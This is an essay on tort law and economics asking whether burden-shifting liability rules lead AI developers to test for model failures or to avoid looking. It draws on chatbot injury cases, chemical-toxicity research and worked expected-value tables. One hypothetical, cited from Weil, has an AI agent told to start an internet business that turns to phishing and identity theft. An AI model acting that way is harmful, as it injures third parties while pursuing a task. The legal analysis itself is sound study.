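# Do burden-shifting liability rules make AI developers look for model failures, or avoid looking?

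## How burden-shifting works and why knowledge can be costly

A burden-shifting liability rule makes a defendant disprove something that an injured person would normally have to prove, such as carelessness. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed rules of this kind for companies that develop AI models, largely because the company holds most of the evidence about why its model behaved as it did. The rule applies in court, after an injury, but long before any injury, the prospect of facing it may change how hard a developer looks for failures in its models. Looking means testing before release, monitoring in use and investigating incidents. All of this leaves records that a claimant's lawyer can ask to see.

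The liability rules discussed here are part of tort law, the largely judge-made law under which people sue for compensation when somebody injures them. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), ordinary negligence is so far the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

### What the injured person has to prove

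Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller he can take in a day. The chatbot gives a figure four times the safe dose. He takes that much, damages his liver, and sues the developer.

In negligence he must prove four things, which Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. Damage is easy here, since the hospital has the records. So is duty. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. (Had the chatbot merely talked him out of his savings, he would have had a harder time. Courts recognize a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.)

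The first difficulty is proving breach, the failure to take reasonable care. The man has to show what a reasonable developer would have done and that this one did not do it. He might show, for example, that careful developers test a model on a large set of dosage questions before release and that this one did not. Courts will give weight to safety statutes and industry practice, but these may not help in a case Weil describes, in which a user tells a software agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent takes up phishing and identity theft. The victims might have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and perhaps nobody can. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because a court can find it careless to release a model at all when a large risk remains. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous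 behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

Causation has two links in the painkiller case. The chatbot's answer must have led to the overdose, which a transcript may establish. The developer's lapse must also have made a difference, meaning that a dosage test would have exposed the error and a reasonable developer would then have fixed it. To prove the second link, the man needs information about the inner workings of the model or the company. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes hypothetical injuries involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. Even assuming a cooperative defendant who hands over documentation, training data and logs, the paper finds serious technical obstacles for an expert trying to prove fault or defect. A trained model picks up statistical patterns from data, so the expert may have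 no faulty instruction to identify.

Under strict liability, the man would not have to prove breach. He would recover by showing that the developer's activity caused his injury, however careful the developer had been. American courts reserve the general form of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people conduct them with reasonable care. Storing explosives in a town is a typical example, and courts are slow to recognize new ones.

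Product liability focuses on the chatbot instead of the company's conduct. The man would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, roughly meaning less safe than the public may fairly expect, and that the defect injured him. American product liability mixes strict and negligence-like rules, and it is still unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a "product". *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, came close to testing that question. In 2025, a federal court let several claims go forward on allegations that included product design. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the court did not rule on the merits, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

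### Two burdens, and what a presumption does to them

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on a point for the jury to consider that point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Both normally start with the plaintiff. The traditional reason, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, is that the plaintiff is the one disturbing the natural order of things.

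These burdens matter even to a claimant who would win. Ramakrishnan thinks a claimant with an egregious chatbot injury could probably find proof of breach. But the search costs money, and the uncertainty lowers the settlement she can expect, so she may never sue.

A presumption is the standard tool for shifting a burden. Kenneth Broun, in *The Unfulfillable Promise of One Rule for All Presumptions*, defines a true presumption as a rule under which proof of one group of facts establishes another fact. It is rebuttable if the other side may disprove the second fact. For example, a legislature might require courts to presume breach once the man proves that the chatbot gave plainly dangerous medical advice.

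How much that helps him depends on which burden moves. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, only the burden of production moves by default. A developer that offers no evidence loses the point, but one that calls an engineer to testify about its dosage testing has met its burden, and the man must still persuade the jury. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301* (2014) makes the party facing the presumption prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true. There, a jury that cannot choose between the engineer and the man's expert must find a breach. A drafter who writes only "breach shall be presumed" therefore leaves much of the rule to whichever court hears the case. Broun argues that no single default can work for every presumption, because the policies behind them differ.

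The usual policy argument for the heavier version is that the defendant has better access to the records. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) makes this argument in a different kind of dispute, over whether a model derives from an earlier one that a court has already found unlawful. The article borrows from process-patent law, where Congress decided that shifting the burden of production was not enough. Once the patent holder makes a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer must prove that it used a non-infringing process. The article argues that training records are just as uniquely in the developer's control. That reasoning fits a dosage test that the developer ran but didn't disclose. It fits less well when the developer never ran the test, because there is no record.

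A gentler device, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets an accident serve as evidence of carelessness. Bryan Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that it suits robots well because a claimant can prove fault without finding the faulty line of code. Accounts of its strength differ. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it as presuming carelessness and shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, while Ramakrishnan treats it as a permissive inference, which allows the jury to find a breach from the accident alone but does not require it to.

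He wants courts to build a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" on that model. A claimant who shows that an AI model behaved in a clearly flawed way would reach the jury with no further evidence of breach. In a bolder version, the developer would bear the burden of persuasion. Courts might count behavior as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional tort when done by a human, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. Quadrupling a safe dose looks like a malfunction, but a plausible diagnosis that turns out wrong probably isn't one. Courts would infer breach on the reasoning that, after so gross a failure, the developer either neglected some precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

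### Presuming breach, defect or causation

If the court presumes breach, the developer responds with evidence that it took care, including what tests it ran, what it fixed, and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The man still has to prove causation.

A presumption of defect is different because the developer must show that the chatbot was as safe as people could fairly expect, however diligently it was tested. A thousand careful tests that all found the same dosage error would defeat the developer's defense.

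Under a presumption of causation, the man typically has to prove the lapse, and the developer must then rebut the presumption that the lapse caused the injury. It might show that no reasonable test would have caught this error, or produce a log in which he mentions having already taken the pills. The European Union's revised product liability rules contain presumptions of both defect and causation.

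Each version therefore makes a different kind of record useful to the developer. A developer that faces only a presumption of breach has more reason to document its procedures than to find out whether its chatbot hurt anyone.

### What developers can see and outsiders cannot

Before release, a developer runs evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how often it does it. In the painkiller case, the developer might ask the model several thousand questions about medicines, phrased in many ways, and count the dangerous answers. "Red teams" also try to provoke bad behavior. Neither method is exhaustive. Ramakrishnan points out that modest additional training, or extra software around the model, can bring out abilities the developer never saw.

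After release, automated systems and staff can watch for worrying conversations and attempts to get around safeguards, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download, it can no longer monitor or correct the copies. Investigating a failure means pulling the logs, reproducing the answer and checking who else received it.

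The resulting files include test scores, risk assessments, usage logs and the messages in which employees argue about whether the model is ready. Litigants already fight over this material. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health, and that the model passed.

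Outsiders have few substitutes for these files. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that frontier developers' practices are often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan notes that independent evaluators depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation for access, and that former employees of those companies founded and staff many of the leading groups. He supposes that some of them still hold stock in those companies. A claimant who obtained every document she asked for could still struggle to find an expert willing to explain them to a jury. If the developer does not look for a failure, quite possibly nobody else will until it injures someone.

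### Knowing, and being in a position to know

If the developer's own test had shown dangerous doses in 2% of answers and a manager had read the result, the developer would have had actual knowledge. If it ran no such test but any reasonable developer would have, courts can attribute constructive knowledge to it, meaning they treat it as knowing what a reasonable developer in its position would have found out. Either kind often satisfies a rule that requires knowledge. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that it is too harmful for anyone to use. Ignorance alone is no defense, and courts often equate willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a suspected problem, with actual knowledge.

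Actual knowledge is still more dangerous to a defendant than constructive knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule that tugboat operators had to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of the trade. It argues that safety logs and risk assessments likewise create a duty to act on them, and that a developer who ignores warnings it already has is arguably in a worse position than an operator who never acquired a radio. That gives developers a reason to be careful about collecting such warnings. Actual knowledge can also expose a developer to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and which courts may award for consciously disregarding a known and substantial danger. Actual knowledge is also easier to prove. One email may be enough, whereas proving constructive knowledge requires the plaintiff to reconstruct a test that nobody ran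 and persuade a jury of what it would have found.

### Two predictions

Supporters of burden-shifting expect it to make developers look more for model failures. A developer that doesn't have to prove anything can wait for the claimant's case to fail. Once it must disprove carelessness, it needs evidence that it took care, and it will have little to offer if it did not check for failures. Weil, arguing for liability in general, expects it to push companies to find risks that no regulator has listed and to test models harder before deployment. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that precautions make injuries less likely and also make a finding of negligence less likely when an injury happens anyway. Under a negligence rule, Ramakrishnan writes, a company's general counsel can tell its leadership that good testing offers some protection against ruinous damages. He thinks a little of this incentive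 survives even when the developer bears the burden of persuasion, because the developer still has a small chance of convincing a jury that it took care.

The opposite prediction starts from the test that found the 2%. If the developer could not fix the problem, or released the model before fixing it, the man now has evidence that the chatbot gives dangerous doses and that the company knew. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) made the classic version of this argument about chemicals, where safety research could give claimants the proof they lacked. Ramakrishnan sees the same danger in AI, where a careful record may prove reasonable care but also creates "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". On this view, a bad result is just as damaging after the burden moves. The developer may therefore prefer to run the tests it expects to pass, enough to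 give its witness something to testify about, and avoid investigating the more worrying questions.

Both sides can accept that test records help some defendants and hurt others. They disagree about how the same jury would treat a developer with the 2% figure in its files and a developer with no test records.

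## What a developer gains by not knowing under ordinary rules

A burden-shifting rule encourages developers to look for model failures only if it reduces what they gain under ordinary negligence law by not knowing about them. The most detailed account of such gains is about chemicals. Wagner argued in 1997 that American courts had made it rational for chemical manufacturers never to find out whether their products cause cancer or birth defects.

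### Why an untested chemical is hard to sue over

A factory worker might handle a solvent for ten years and develop leukemia twenty years later. Leukemia has many causes. Before a jury can consider whether the solvent caused hers, she needs research showing that it can cause leukemia in anybody. Lawyers call this general causation. Wagner found that every court required some such research, and some insisted on epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of exposed people.

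The worker can't realistically produce evidence that the solvent harmed her. In the mid-1990s it cost $2 million to $4 million to test one chemical for cancer, and her time limit for suing might run out before an epidemiological study finished. Government laboratories couldn't test enough chemicals either. By 1987 they had completed animal cancer studies on only 308 substances, and each study took six to eight years. The manufacturer is much better placed to do the research. It knows what is in the solvent, and trade secret law may let it hide that from everyone else. It also receives the complaints, and it can still change the formula before launch. If it decides not to do the research, probably nobody else will, and the worker's case will then fail however careless the company was.

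If the company does the research, a bad result gives the claimant evidence of general causation and, if sales continue, an argument for punitive damages. A good result may not protect the company. Some states give a complete defense to a manufacturer whose testing matched the best science of its day, but others don't, and claimants usually choose where to sue. A company whose testing fell slightly short loses the defense, and its own test records help the claimant's case.

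Courts recognize a duty to test. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, quotes the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a seller is responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed. But a claimant must also prove that the failure to test led to an injury, and for that she needs the results of the tests the company didn't run.

Margaret Berger made a related argument in *Eliminating General Causation*, also published in 1997, in the *Columbia Law Review*. She called causation "the central, decisive factor in mass tort litigation". A company that expects lawsuits therefore has good reason to keep evidence of causation scarce by not running tests and not disclosing what it learns. Lin cites her on the pressure managers face to produce short-term profits. Testing costs money and publishing a hazard hurts sales immediately, while the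 lawsuit may arrive after the manager has moved to another firm. Berger proposed eliminating the requirement to prove general causation.

### Gaps that testing could have filled

Some of the evidence the worker needs would be missing however hard anyone looked. A laboratory would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Scientists also can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, so they must guess how well results in rats carry over to humans. Wagner calls such gaps "trans-scientific", the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that scientists can ask but can't answer using science.

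She contrasts them with "preventable" uncertainty, which exists only because nobody ran an available test. A basic screening test on bacteria cost $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical. Courts made the claimant bear both kinds of uncertainty, although the manufacturer could have removed the preventable kind cheaply. She proposes shifting the burden of proving causation to manufacturers that fail to do basic testing.

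The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A dosage test on the painkiller chatbot can measure how often it errs on ordinary questions, but can't establish that it will never err in any conversation. A rule drafted without this distinction could punish a developer for failing to run a test that nobody knows how to design. As evaluation methods improve, uncertainty that was unavoidable when a developer released one model may also become preventable by the time it releases the next.

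### The evidence that manufacturers chose ignorance

Wagner begins by claiming that no toxicity research is available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The figure comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, and it is slightly too high. The Council divided 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals into three groups by production volume and estimated from a sample that the share with no toxicity information ranged from 76% to 82% across the groups. The average, weighted by group size, is about 79%.

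Among regulated products, the Council found no toxicity information for 25% of drugs and their inactive ingredients, and for 38% of pesticides and their ingredients. Testing requirements probably explain much of the difference. The threat of lawsuits doesn't explain it, because injured people could sue the makers of all these products.

Later figures for the most heavily used chemicals were better, though still poor. Lin reports a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above a million pounds a year. Nearly half had no publicly available toxicity information, and only 7% had a full basic set. Wagner thought it unlikely that many companies were testing in secret and holding unpublished results, because manufacturers had seen what happened to firms caught with bad results in their files.

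She also collected her own data. From a federal list of chemicals whose releases companies must report to the public, she picked 109 for which the EPA had too little information to estimate toxicity in any of five categories of harm. She dropped 66 because either two databases used different names for the same chemical or her searches couldn't separate it from better-known related chemicals. For each of the remaining 43, she counted the patents that mentioned it, the laboratory studies and human studies of it, and the published court opinions about injuries from it.

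Patents typically outnumbered toxicity studies by between ten and a thousand to one. The number of patents had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies (0.09, where 1 is perfect). University or research-institute staff wrote 95% of the 195 studies of people. Wagner concludes that manufacturers were investing heavily in new uses for these chemicals and much less in learning whether they were safe. That is plausible, although a patent count is a rough measure of spending and she acknowledges that the 43 chemicals are not a random sample.

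Her other main result is weaker than it looks. Across the 43 chemicals, the number of epidemiological studies and the number of court opinions correlated at 0.94, which she takes as evidence that research invites litigation. But her appendix lists no studies and no opinions for 24 of the chemicals. Much of the correlation comes from chromium and from three forms of xylene, which each have 16 studies and 14 opinions, presumably the same ones counted three times. Without these four rows, the correlation falls below 0.6.

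It is also uncertain whether lawsuits lead to research or result from it. Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, multiplied after a 1979 study suggested a link to birth defects. The lawsuits then attracted more research, and scientists came to agree that the drug had a weak effect at most.

Wagner concedes that nobody can prove tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards. Tests are expensive, competitors can use published results for free, and buyers can't tell a tested solvent from an untested one. Any of these would discourage research even if nobody ever sued. Her figures show that manufacturers left a great deal undiscovered, but not how much of that was due to tort rules.

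### Why the problem could be worse in frontier AI

Ramakrishnan thinks any liability to pay compensation gives a company some reason not to investigate or disclose the harm it may have caused. He finds this especially disturbing in frontier AI, where a few developers hold so much of the expertise and technology that everyone else relies on them to discover the risks. Some of the most serious dangers, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. He thinks getting better evidence about them is perhaps the most urgent task in governing AI.

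He also describes regulation of these models before release as "anemic". The comparison between drugs and ordinary chemicals suggests why that matters. A drug company has to run certain trials regardless of the litigation risk. Where no regulator requires a test, a developer can weigh the risk of creating damaging evidence against its reasons for wanting to know, and may decide not to run the test. The threat of damages adds little to those reasons when a failure could bankrupt the company, because the company can't lose more than it has.

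Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Ramakrishnan judges the disincentive worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another. The painkiller case suggests how both could be true. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach, so a file recording dangerous doses in 2% of answers is less of a threat to the developer, though it could still support punitive damages. But a record of careful testing is no longer a defense, and the dispute moves to whether the chatbot caused the injury. A developer worried about litigation would then have more reason to avoid keeping logs or investigating complaints. The worker with leukemia would be no better off, since she would still have to prove general causation.

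How a company releases a model also affects how much evidence exists. A company that publishes its model's weights receives no logs from people who run their own copies, so the only transcript of a dangerous answer may be on the user's computer. Developers have better reasons than this to publish weights, and Ramakrishnan mentions the benefits for independent safety research. Still, if a liability rule makes logs serve mainly as evidence against the company that keeps them, publishing weights becomes slightly more attractive.

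### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Wagner limited her argument to injuries that take years to appear and have many possible causes. She accepted that causation is usually much easier to prove when the injury is immediate or when a disease is so rare and distinctive that it points to one product.

Many chatbot injuries can be traced to their cause without an epidemiologist. If a man takes pills soon after reading a chatbot's answer, the conversation is probably still in his account. Lawsuits over these injuries also arrive sooner than those that depend on epidemiology. According to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the family sued in August 2025. A manager who skips a test may still be in the same job when the claim arrives.

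Outsiders can also do some of the missing research. An expert working for the man could run a dosage test on the chatbot without knowing anything about its training, whereas a chemist who can't find out what is in a solvent has no equivalent test. But the expert needs the version the man used, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn it since the injury. Outsiders also can't examine a model that a company uses only internally. And finding the error today doesn't prove that a reasonable developer would have found and fixed it before release.

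Other AI injuries are more like leukemia. Suppose a user becomes steadily more depressed over a year of conversations with a companion chatbot. Isolation or an earlier illness might explain her depression equally well, and to show that the chatbot can have this effect, she may need a study of thousands of users, using data that the developer holds. A business whose network criminals break into may never learn that a model wrote the attack code, or which one. In cases like these, a developer that doesn't investigate could have something close to the immunity that Wagner described.

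Quick, visible injuries don't guarantee that a company will look for the cause, either. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 relatively serious complaints about its tampons. When a customer cooperated, it checked whether the tampons left in her box met manufacturing specifications. By the time of a later trial over toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, the company still hadn't studied whether tampons contributed to infection. The federal Center for Disease Control had found the bacterium responsible within weeks of starting its second study, in 1980. A developer could similarly confirm that its safety filter was switched on without ever investigating why the model gave a harmful answer.

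For the most visible chatbot injuries, then, the developer gets less protection from not testing than the solvent maker did, but faces about the same penalty for knowing.

### What pushes the other way

Constructive knowledge reduces the gain from ignorance. Lin cites a 1990 federal appeals decision holding that a court could treat an asbestos manufacturer as knowing what it should have learned from its own tests or from others in the industry who were testing. A developer that never checked its chatbot's medical advice would face a similar argument, which would be strong if its competitors routinely run such checks. The argument is weaker for a failure that nobody has seen before, because the claimant can't point to an established test. Ignorance therefore helps a developer most with unfamiliar failures, which outsiders are also least likely to look for.

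A developer also has commercial reasons to look for failures. Customers notice when a coding assistant breaks their software and can switch to a competitor, whereas buyers of a solvent had no way of noticing that it caused cancer. But customers' reactions are a poor guide to rare failures and to harmful behavior that users enjoy, such as a chatbot agreeing with a delusion. A developer could test its model thoroughly for usefulness and learn very little about either.

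Early knowledge is valuable if the company acts on it. Claimants' lawyers estimated that A.H. Robins could have recalled the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many thousands of women, for about $50 million in 1974. By 1985 the company had spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can often correct a fault for less than a recall like that would cost, by retraining the model or adding a filter. A developer therefore has the most incentive to look when it expects to be able to fix what it finds. If it has already published the weights or doesn't know how to remove the behavior, finding the fault brings the legal risk without much of the benefit.

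Ramakrishnan cites studies suggesting that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the damages they might have to pay. That fear should encourage them to prevent injuries, but it also gives them another reason to avoid writing memos that a newspaper would print.

Finally, juries sometimes punish a company for not testing, even when the claimant's proof of causation is weak. In a 1991 Bendectin trial in Texas, the jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which the judge later halved. Several jurors said in interviews that they had spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. Wagner suspects that juries in such cases were setting aside the causation rule because the company's own neglect had left the claimant without evidence. In experiments, too, mock juries that heard only about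 causation found for the claimant less often than those that also heard about the defendant's carelessness.

Some judges have reasoned similarly. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the claimants' proof because the chemical plant had failed to monitor and record its own toxic releases. But neither side can be sure that a company will be punished for ignorance. Many cases end before a jury hears them, and the Texas Supreme Court threw out the Bendectin award in 1997 because it found no adequate evidence of causation.

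## Calculating whether a rule rewards looking

Angry juries and departing customers increase what ignorance costs a developer, while weak proof of causation reduces it. Which effect is stronger depends on the amounts involved. Economists compare them by expected value, which is the size of a cost multiplied by its probability. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), someone treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. A person or company that cares only about averages in this way is called "risk-neutral".

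Shavell also shows why more precaution isn't always better. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100, and its probability is 15% with no care, 10% if the company spends 3 on care, and 8% if it spends 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. The middle level is best for society, even though the highest level prevents more accidents.

Unlike other precautions, testing prevents no harm by itself, so it is valuable only if the developer would act differently after seeing the result.

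### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot. The figures below are invented, and the example assumes the test never raises a false alarm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the chatbot is dangerous | 0.1 |
| H | Harm it would then cause | $100m |
| c | Cost of testing | $1m |
| s | Chance that the test detects a danger that exists | 0.8 |
| f | Cost of a fix, which removes the harm | $20m |
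| q | Chance that the injured people win full compensation | 0.1 |

A developer that doesn't look expects to pay pqH, which is 0.1 × 0.1 × $100m, or $1.0m. A developer that looks, and fixes what it finds, pays for the test, sometimes pays for the fix, and can still lose a lawsuit over a danger that the test missed:

c + p[sf + (1 − s)qH] = $1m + 0.1 × ($16m + $2m) = $2.8m

Society bears the harm whoever wins in court, so its expected cost is pH = $10m if the developer doesn't look and c + p[sf + (1 − s)H] = $4.6m if it does. Not looking saves the developer $1.8m but costs society as a whole $5.4m.

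Rearranging the formula shows why. Looking is cheaper for the developer only if

ps(qH − f) > c

A developer saves money by looking only if the expected saving from a fix exceeds the cost of the test. That saving is the liability the fix would avoid minus the cost of the fix, all multiplied by the chance of finding a danger. Here the fix costs $20m and avoids only $10m in expected liability, so even with a free test, looking would cost the developer $1.8m, compared with $1.0m for not looking. Subsidizing the test would therefore not persuade the developer to look. A free fix would not be enough either if the test still cost $1m, because looking would then cost $1.2m.

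Raising q does change the answer, because looking becomes the cheaper choice once the injured people have a better than 32.5% chance of winning. In this example, the developer saves money by looking only if it expects to pay for about a third or more of the harm it causes.

Lost business counts toward that third. If a dangerous answer would cost the developer another $22.5m in departing customers, whether or not anybody sued, the developer would be on the borderline between looking and not looking even at q = 0.1. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, describe an idealized market in which this pressure is enough without liability. Buyers can see how much care a firm has taken and pay less for a riskier product, so liability adds only legal fees. The result depends on buyers knowing as much as the firm does, and on the firm learning nothing privately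 after the sale. Neither is true of a chatbot whose developer keeps the test results and the logs. The idealized market also leaves out people who never bought anything from the developer, such as the victims of a phishing campaign.

### How the liability rule changes the answer

The next table applies several liability rules to the same developer. "Perfect courts" always identify who caused the harm and award exactly its amount.

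| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society, for comparison | $10.0m | $4.6m |
| Ordinary liability, claimants win 10% of the time | $1.0m | $2.8m |
| Strict liability, perfect courts | $10.0m | $4.6m |
| Strict liability, causation provable 10% of the time | $1.0m | $2.8m |
| Negligence, perfect courts, failing to test is a breach | $10.0m | $2.6m |
| Negligence, perfect courts, care judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $2.6m |

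Under strict liability with perfect courts, q is 1 and the developer's costs equal society's, so the developer makes the best choice for society. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, reached this conclusion for risk-neutral companies in general. So did Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, who studied the decision to pay a lawyer for advice about future liability.

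The conclusion fails if claimants usually can't prove causation. Under strict liability they don't have to prove breach, but if they can show only 10% of the time that the chatbot caused the harm, q is still 10% and the developer still prefers not to look. A drafter therefore needs to know why claimants are losing. Suppose their 10% chance combines a 20% chance of proving breach with a 50% chance of proving causation. Strict liability then raises q to 50%, above the 32.5% threshold. If breach is easy to prove and causation nearly impossible, strict liability barely raises q.

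Kaplow and Shavell also found that companies have too much incentive to buy advice about mistakes the courts are likely to make, whether liability is strict or based on negligence. In the example, a developer that expected perfect courts would run the test, but such advice could lead it to cancel. If its lawyers explained that claimants can prove causation only 10% of the time, canceling the test would save the developer $1.8m and cost society $5.4m.

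Negligence is harder to analyze because the court has to decide what reasonable care means for a developer that didn't test. The court could judge the developer by the information it had. Without a test, the developer would have had to spend $20m on a fix to prevent an expected $10m of harm, so doing nothing was reasonable and the developer pays nothing. A competitor that tested pays $2.6m for the test and the occasional fix, so under this rule testing costs more than not testing.

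The court could instead treat the failure to learn as a breach, a rule Shavell (1992) calls "complete" negligence. A developer that didn't test then pays for all the harm, an expected $10m, while one that tested still pays $2.6m. Switching to this rule turns the developer's $2.6m loss from testing into a $7.4m gain, a far larger effect than any plausible change in the price of testing would have.

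In practice the gain would be smaller, because under ordinary law liability also depends on whether the missing test would have made a difference. If courts could determine that, a developer that skipped the test would escape liability for the 20% of dangers the test would have missed, and would expect to pay $8m. If claimants usually can't show what the test would have found, the figure could fall close to zero again.

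Complete negligence can also give developers too much reason to look. The developer that tested pays only $2.6m of the $4.6m cost to society, because victims bear the harm from dangers the test missed. It would pay up to $8.4m for a test worth only $6.4m to society. This is why Kaplow and Shavell call the incentive to acquire information under negligence excessive. For frontier AI, where developers are often the only people who can look, a little wasted testing seems minor compared with the ignorance that the other version of negligence encourages.

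A third version avoids the waste by requiring developers to act as if they had the information only when it was worth its cost. A court applying this version would excuse a developer for skipping the test if it cost $7m, but not if it cost $1m. This is difficult to apply because the court has to estimate the value of a test that nobody ran.

All these calculations assume that a developer knows what the standard of care requires. Daughety and Reinganum cite a 1986 analysis by Craswell and Calfee in which uncertainty about that standard made negligence resemble strict liability. In the example, a developer that tests but can't be sure of satisfying the jury faces a cost between $2.6m and $4.6m. Making the developer carry the burden of persuasion moves that cost toward $4.6m. This does little to weaken the incentive to test as long as a developer that doesn't test still pays $10m. It weakens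 the incentive more when claimants have trouble proving causation against either developer.

### Launching despite a finding

So far the developer has fixed every danger it found. At q = 0.1 it wouldn't want to, because the fix costs $20m and launching without it exposes the developer to $10m of expected liability. If findings carried no extra legal risk, it would launch without the fix, and the $1m it spent on testing would have made nobody safer.

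Now suppose that a record of the finding raises the claimants' chance of winning to 90% and the payment, including punitive damages, to $150m. The expected cost of launching is then 0.9 × $150m, or $135m. Fixing the danger is much cheaper than launching with it, so a developer that knows about the danger will fix it.

But the developer can work this out before it runs the test. It can avoid the $135m by fixing what it finds or by not running the test, and not running it is cheaper ($1.0m against $2.8m). The penalty for knowing therefore gives the developer a strong reason to act on a bad result, but no reason to look for one.

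In these figures, the developer avoids looking mainly because claimants so rarely win against a developer that didn't look. Even without the penalty, a developer that looked and then launched anyway would expect to pay $2.0m, compared with $1.0m for not looking. If a legislature removed the penalty but left claimants' odds of winning unchanged, the developer would still skip the test, and it wouldn't fix any danger it discovered by accident.

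The developer has less reason to look when the danger has no cheap fix. Suppose the developer could prevent the harm only by withdrawing a chatbot that would have earned it $60m. The expected cost of looking rises to $6.0m, and the developer prefers to look only if the claimants' chance of winning exceeds 72.5%. If the chatbot is worth more than $135m, the developer would launch it even with the finding in its files, and the expected cost of looking would be $12.0m.

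### When a professional user can also check

A user can catch some failures after the AI has answered. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyze a professional, such as a doctor, who receives a recommendation from an AI system. The professional can spend effort checking whether the recommendation is a hallucination (a plausible but false output). The developer can invest in making hallucinations rarer, but the professional can't see how much it has invested.

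If the doctor is liable for harm to patients, she has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests and the doctor checks less. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the doctor liable is better only when her checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough, society can do without the checking and gains more from the developer's investment. During the transition, though, a more accurate system may lead doctors to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

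A burden-shifting rule aimed at developers could therefore make doctors look less for failures while developers look more. One remedy in the analysis is to let the developer escape liability if the doctor failed to supervise the system, provided a court can establish whether she did. None of this helps the man who asked a chatbot about painkillers, since no professional reviewed the answer before he saw it. The analysis also treats the developer's investment as improving the system, and doesn't consider that an investigation might uncover a danger and create evidence of it.

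### Insurance

An insured developer pays a premium, and its insurer compensates the victims. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, show that insurance can leave a company worse off for obtaining information about a risk. They cite evidence that insurance covers much of the liability in other fields. American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and one study found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay out of theirs.

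In the worked example, under strict liability with perfect courts, an insurer that charges the expected cost of claims would charge a developer $10m if it had not tested. If the developer tests before it buys insurance, it has a 92% chance of a clean result, which lowers its premium to about $2.2m and brings its total cost, including the test, to $3.2m. It also has an 8% chance of discovering a danger and spending $21m on the test and the fix. Testing therefore lowers the average cost to $4.6m but replaces a certain cost with an uncertain one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this uncertainty "classification risk". A company that dislikes uncertainty enough will refuse to take it on, even when the information is free.

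In this example the company would have to be extremely cautious to give up an average saving of $5.4m. Much milder caution could outweigh a small saving. The danger is probably greatest for a start-up that a $21m bill would ruin. A company with billions in the bank has little reason to care about a gamble of this size.

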